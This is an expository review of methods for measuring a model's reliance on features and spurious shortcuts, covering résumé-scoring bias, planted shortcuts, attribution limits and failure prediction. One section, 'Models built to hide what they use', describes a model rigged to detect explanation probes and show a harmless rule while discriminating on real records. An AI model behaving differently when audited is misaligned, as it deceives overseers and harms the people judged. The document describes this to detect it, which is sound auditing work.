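In *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), a language model summarised each résumé under eight names, one for each combination of four ethnic groups and two genders. GPT-4o-mini then scored the applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10, based only on the sentence that evaluated the applicant. The average scores of the eight groups did not differ significantly. But in 57% of cases the eight versions of the same résumé did not all get the same score, and in 14% the highest and lowest scores were at least 2 points apart.

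Nghiem and colleagues also measured how much the wording of the evaluation changed when they reran the model with the same name. Of the cases with unusually large changes after a name swap, 72% to 88% also had them after a rerun, so most of the instability came from résumés on which the model was unstable even without a name change. Instability was more common for applicants who had held many jobs and, for most models, for those who matched the job less well, so these would be sensible subgroups to check separately.

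### Models built to hide what they use

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can also hide a model's reliance on a feature deliberately. LIME and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, both explain a model by observing its output on many perturbed inputs. These inputs often look artificial, so a developer can add a detector for them. The model then applies a discriminatory rule to real records and a harmless rule to records that look artificial, so the explanation mostly describes the harmless rule.

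Reliance sensitivity is harder to fool completely because it compares predictions before and after a change, and the "before" prediction comes from a real record. Suppose a lender's model rejects every applicant from one racial group, who make up half of the applicants. The model also has a detector for records that look artificial, and it decides those by whether the last digit of the phone number is even. If shuffling race always triggers the detector, about half of the decisions change. But shuffling any other column that triggers the detector also changes about half of them. Race then seems no more important than a random control, and the measurer might dismiss its effect as a general reaction to strange inputs.

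Natural-looking perturbations expose the trick because they do not trigger the detector. The measurer could change race only in records where the new value fits the other columns, or compare real applicants who differ in race but are otherwise similar. The model then applies its discriminatory rule, and the decision changes whenever the applicant's race changes to or from the rejected group. However, the other columns may leave few realistic alternatives, and conditional permutation changes nothing when two columns are identical. When many unrelated perturbations cause similarly large changes, the measurer should try a more realistic operator before concluding that no feature stands out.

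### What a low core score leaves open

The core features can get a low score even when the network has learned them, as *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* and *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) both report. The last layer, which combines the features into an answer, may give them too little weight.

Suppose the earlier layers of a cow classifier detect both shape and grass, and the last layer computes

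z = −3 + 0.5 × shape + 6 × grass

For a cow on grass, removing the shape lowers the probability of "cow" from 0.971 to 0.953, a change of only 0.018. Now keep the earlier layers fixed and retrain the last one on a small balanced dataset, in which cows and other animals appear on grass equally often. Grass no longer helps to predict the label, so the new last layer might be

z = −3 + 6 × shape + 0 × grass

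Removing the shape now lowers the probability from 0.953 to 0.047, a change of 0.906. The earlier layers are the same in both models. If they had never learned to detect the shape, no choice of weights in the last layer could have produced this result.

Retraining the last layer is a useful follow-up to a low core score. If accuracy improves on new photographs of cows away from grass and of other animals on grass, the network had already learned useful core features, and retraining that layer may be enough. If accuracy does not improve, the earlier layers probably need more training, although the balanced dataset used for retraining may have been too small. The original score was still correct, because it described how the model made its predictions before retraining.

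The retrained model should be tested for reliance too. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to realistic medical data. They found that it can raise accuracy in the worst-performing group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

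## Checking the measurement against known answers

Nobody knows how much an ordinary trained model depends on each feature, so its reliance scores can't be checked directly. Researchers instead test the measurement on models whose dependence they know. They can plant a shortcut (a spurious feature that is easy to learn) in the training data, or build the dependence into a model by hand. A table simulated from a known formula gives less certainty, because the trained model may have learned something other than the formula.

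### Planting a shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in three image tasks. One task was to sort X-rays of children's hands by the age of the bones. Their procedure, extended to check a reliance score, has six steps:

1. Choose a mark that has no bearing on the label, such as a hospital tag.
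2. Paste the tag onto the training images of one class, such as children before puberty, and train a model.
3. Train a control model in the same way on the same images without the tag.
4. Take test images that each model assigns to other classes, paste the tag onto them, and count how many move to the tagged class.
5. Run the reliance measurement on both models. The tag should score high in the first and close to zero in the control.
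6. Repeat with the tag on a smaller share of the class, and check that the score falls as the dependence weakens.

Step 4 is necessary because a model may not learn the tag. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as dependent on a shortcut if its predictions changed for more than 85% of the images, and as a normal control if they changed for fewer than 10% for every class and every shortcut they tried.

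Step 4 is a trustworthy perturbation test because the pasted tag looks exactly as it did in training, so it can serve as the standard for checking a less certain operator, such as noise over the tag. If noise over the tag on young children's X-rays changes few answers, the noise may have left the tag readable, or the bones may have supported the same answer. Adding the noise to tagged X-rays of older children separates these explanations, because their bones and the tag point to different answers.

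*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives an example of step 6. As the researchers pasted a patch onto a growing share of the dog photographs in a training set, the model got worse at recognising ships with the patch and dogs without it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) used four shortcut rates to test methods that score how much a model uses real concepts. Those scores should fall along with the model's accuracy on clean images. The proposed method's scores did, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets, but none of the three versions of a rival method passed on both. A method could easily distinguish a heavily dependent model from a control and still fail this graded test.

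Testing a method on the control model shows whether it raises false alarms. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) planted markers in the images or the text given to classifiers that use both. Its method flagged every case in which an image marker drove the prediction and 73.8% of the cases with a text marker, and it raised no false alarms. But each test group started with only 10 to 15 inputs, so the test could have missed a modest false-alarm rate.

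For text, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends a protocol by Bastings and colleagues that plants particular words and checks whether an explanation method ranks them near the top. The more common test compares a method's rankings with the words people consider evidence, but the model may use other words.

### Building the dependence in by hand

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) made 130 models by joining two existing networks, with no training. One network detects an object, such as a bench, and the other checks for a condition, such as a beach setting. If the object is present but the condition isn't met, the combined model lowers its score. The researchers set the size of this reduction, and so how strongly the model depends on the condition, although the second network can misjudge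 whether the condition is met.

The team used these models to test an AI agent that looks for dependences without knowing what they are. The agent proposes a feature, generates and edits images to test it, and revises its conclusion if new images contradict it. Li and colleagues also built ten models with two conditions each. The agent found both conditions in four of the five models that required both, but in only one of the five where either was enough. The researchers suggest the agent stopped looking once it had found one. A trained network may be harder to diagnose than any of these models, because its dependence need not be a single on-or-off condition.

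### When nobody suspects the shortcut

A test with planted shortcuts is easier than real use, because the tester knows what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanation methods would help someone who doesn't know about the shortcut. Besides the tag, they planted a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They tested heatmaps of important pixels, TCAV, which scores concepts chosen by the user, and a method that finds the training images that most influenced a prediction.

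When the image contained the tag, the heatmaps highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. But heatmaps from the control model, which did not use the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61. Heatmaps of images without the tag did not reveal the model's reliance on it. The heatmaps and TCAV were also poor at detecting the blur, even when the researchers tested for it.

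The team then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned only some of the participants about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a shortcut:

| Explanation shown | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

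Explanations made people somewhat more doubtful, but only those who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the classifier.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanation methods may reveal unknown shortcuts, based on comparing explanations from models that have a shortcut with explanations from models that don't. Researchers can make that comparison in an experiment, but someone with a single model from a hospital has no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

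Perturbation tests share part of this weakness. They can detect an inconspicuous cue once someone suspects it, and step 4 confirmed the dependence on blur that the explanations showed poorly. But someone who perturbs only the bones and the soft tissue will not discover that the model uses the tag. Perturbing everything outside the core region would alter the tag even if no one suspected it, but the result would not identify the tag as the cause. This test would also miss a cue inside the core region, such as the contrast of the bones on one hospital's scanner.

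### Controlling how useful and how easy a feature is

A planted feature's correlation with the label does not determine how much a model will use it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separately varied a feature's predictivity (how often it alone gives the right label) and its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). In their main experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 90%, and they made the shortcut more available by scaling its values up to 64 times as much as the core feature's.

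To measure reliance, they gave the trained network 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two features. For each, they compared its decision with the one that the shortcut alone would give and the one that the core feature alone would give. When the network agrees with each feature at least half the time, their formula amounts to

reliance = 2 × (share matching the shortcut − share matching the core feature)

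A network that matches the shortcut on 90% of the combinations and the core feature on 60% has a reliance of 0.6. If both features predict the label, the best possible classifier may use both, so Hermann and colleagues subtract that classifier's reliance from the network's and call the result shortcut bias. If the best classifier matches the shortcut on 70% of the combinations and the core feature on 80%, its reliance is −0.2, and the network's shortcut bias is 0.8.

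When both features had a predictivity of 90%, the networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. Linear models showed little of this bias. A single nonlinear layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks had more. In images of a coloured circle and square, a ResNet-18 also relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour was less predictive, which may help explain why classifiers use backgrounds. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, shrinking the background or removing its colour during training made models better at classifying birds in front of the wrong scene.

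A validation that uses only a large, bright tag therefore tests the measurement on an especially easy case. It should include faint and small marks too, with step 4 to confirm that the model learned them. It may also need more than one shortcut, because *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that its measure of availability can miss a shortcut that the model learns later than another. The same measure rose as a shortcut became more predictive, so availability and predictiveness are hard to separate outside controlled experiments.

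### Why some attribution scores can be no better than guessing

Feature attribution methods give each feature a score for its contribution to one prediction. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods with two properties:

- Complete: the scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a set of baseline inputs.
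- Linear: if the model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

A model with one feature shows the problem. Suppose the input is 0 and the baseline inputs are −1 and 1. Completeness then requires the feature's score to equal the output at 0 minus the average of the outputs at −1 and 1.

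| Model | Output at −1 | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Responds to small changes around 0? | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Yes | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | No, it is flat near 0 | −0.4 |

Model A ignores the feature and model B responds to it, but both get a score of 0. Like model A, model C doesn't respond to small changes, yet its score is far from 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the class of models is flexible enough, as neural networks usually are, then for any behaviour near the input and any attribution score, some model has both. So no rule based only on the score can guarantee a better result than guessing. If a rule detects a response at least 80% of the time for every model that responds, it also raises a false alarm at least 80% of the time for some model that doesn't.

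The theorem concerns the worst case, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients were also close to guessing in almost every test on networks trained on eight datasets. On tabular data, simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature, and a single pixel rarely matters much.

The theorem doesn't apply to a perturbation test, because the test measures the model's response directly. Changing the feature from 0 to 1 leaves model A's output the same and raises model B's by 0.4. SHAP also runs the model on many inputs, but it combines the outputs into one number, which mixes the model's behaviour near the input with its behaviour far from it.

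The result holds only for the changes and inputs tested. Changing model C's feature from 0 to 0.1 has no effect, while changing it from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.4. Ruling out a response anywhere in a range requires more queries and an assumption about how fast the output can change. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model whose output never changes faster than its input. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would have over a 90% chance of detecting a 1% response to changes of up to 5%. By the same formula, one feature would take about five queries. The number of queries rises steeply with the number of features because the model might respond only to a particular combination of their values.

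### Whether reliance predicts failure on new data

A score can describe a model accurately and still be a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a condition under which reliance on a spurious feature must increase the error. In the new data, the feature must carry no information about the outcome beyond what the core features provide. Then

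squared error = error after averaging out the spurious feature + average squared deviation that the feature causes

Suppose the correct output for a cow is 1, and a model gives 0.8 for cows on grass and 0.4 for cows elsewhere. If half the cows in the new data are on grass, its average output is 0.6. Always giving 0.6 would have a squared error of 0.16. The model's outputs differ from 0.6 by 0.2 in either direction, which adds 0.04 and brings its mean squared error to 0.20. The model would therefore do better without its reliance on grass, but another model that ignores grass could still have a larger error because it is worse at recognising cows.

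*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) found a similar asymmetry in a case study. It measured how strongly a model's internal features depended on each other when they should have been independent, and how much the model's accuracy fell on changed data. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.81. Every model with a large drop in accuracy had strong dependence between its features, but so did some models without a large drop.

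Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested whether adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds. They compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets with two ordinary ones. For half of the 20, the training limited the combined size of the changes to an image, and for the other half it limited the change to any one pixel. On two datasets they measured the background gap, which is how much accuracy falls when the background no longer fits the object:

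| Test | Limit on the combined change | Limit per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| RIVAL10: relative foreground sensitivity | Falls | Falls |
| Salient ImageNet-1M: relative core sensitivity | Falls | Does not fall |
| ImageNet-9: background gap larger than in ordinary ResNets | 9 of 10 models | 5 of 10 models |
| Waterbirds: background gap larger than in ordinary ResNets | 10 of 10 models | 6 of 10 models |

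On ImageNet-9, the ResNet-50 with the strongest training under the combined limit lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own class. The ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7%.

The two noise scores give different results for the models with a per-pixel limit. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that spurious features are weaker in Salient ImageNet-1M because it has 1,000 classes and more varied images. In their theory, a per-pixel limit increases reliance on spurious features only when they are strong compared with the core ones. But the background gaps for these models were also mixed, so it is unclear which score describes them better.

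Most of these tests perturb images, so their agreement is only weak evidence about ordinary photographs. The best evidence there comes from ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings. Adversarially trained models lost more accuracy on ObjectNet than their lower ImageNet accuracy would explain. They had no extra loss on images with added noise or blur, where the background still fits the object. This supports the prediction for adversarially trained models as a group, but ObjectNet also varies the viewpoint and rotation of the objects, so backgrounds may not explain all of the loss.

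Reliance on one feature does not necessarily predict every kind of failure. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) cites a training method that made a network rely more on shape without making it more robust to common kinds of image damage.

### Predicting which model will fail

The most direct test so far is from Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*. They asked 40 vision-language models whether particular objects were in an image. To measure reliance on a cue, they edited 100 images so that the cue suggested the wrong answer, and subtracted the error under a matched control edit. They then predicted each model's error on a new set of questions:

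predicted error = error on ordinary questions + reliance × share of questions where the cue misleads

Suppose model A has an ordinary error of 10% and a reliance of 0.40, while model B has an ordinary error of 15% and a reliance of 0.05. A is better if the cue never misleads, but if it misleads on half of the questions, the predicted errors are 30% for A and 17.5% for B. B becomes better once the cue misleads on more than about 14% of questions, so the choice between them depends on how often the cue misleads in a given use.

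Reliance on a word pasted into an image predicted which models would be misled by real stickers with handwritten words. The rank correlation was 0.76 across 30 models and 0.93 across the nine that the researchers had not used to design the score, though with so few models the true value could be as low as 0.58. Reliance also predicted wrong reports of objects that a scene suggests, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across 18 models. On web photographs chosen to provoke such errors, reliance predicted them less well (0.59) than each model's general tendency to answer "yes" (0.70).

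Mohammad and Younis also used the formula to choose a model for new images, with the predictions fixed in advance. On two collections where most questions were misleading, models chosen by the formula had an average error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for models chosen by ordinary error. On a third collection, COCO, the formula gave no clear improvement because almost every model answered the misleading questions correctly.

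The predictions worked only when the edit resembled the real problem. Reliance on pasted text that denied the presence of a visible object correlated at −0.50 with the effect of the stickers, which name an absent object. Reliance measured with yes-or-no questions did not predict how the models ranked when they had to name the object (−0.02). The design of the pasted text also mattered, since a new design changed six models' answers 1.6 to 2.3 times as often as a test with one earlier design had predicted.

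Reliance tests may be most useful where general methods for predicting accuracy fail. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods fail on datasets whose subgroups have strong spurious correlations, but work for subgroups without them.

### What a report should state

"The model relies on the hospital tag" is too vague to check. A better claim would be that pasting the tag onto 500 X-rays of older children moved 62% of them to the youngest group, while pasting a blank label of the same size moved 3%. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know:

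- which version of the model the researchers tested, with what prompt or settings
- where the test inputs came from, how many there were, and whether the researchers selected them by the model's original answers
- what the label means, who sorted the features into core and spurious, and by what rule
- exactly how the researchers changed each group, at what strengths, with examples of the altered inputs
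- the accuracy before and after each change, as well as the flip rate or the average change in probability
- the results of the control perturbations and, for models that answer partly at random, of reruns
- what happened when they changed related features together, and in which subgroups the effect was larger
- how uncertain each result is, and how many features and subgroups they tested in total
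- whether the same procedure found a planted shortcut and gave a score near zero for the control model
- for a prediction about new data, how that data differs from the test inputs, and whether they fixed the prediction before seeing the results
- which plausible features they did not test
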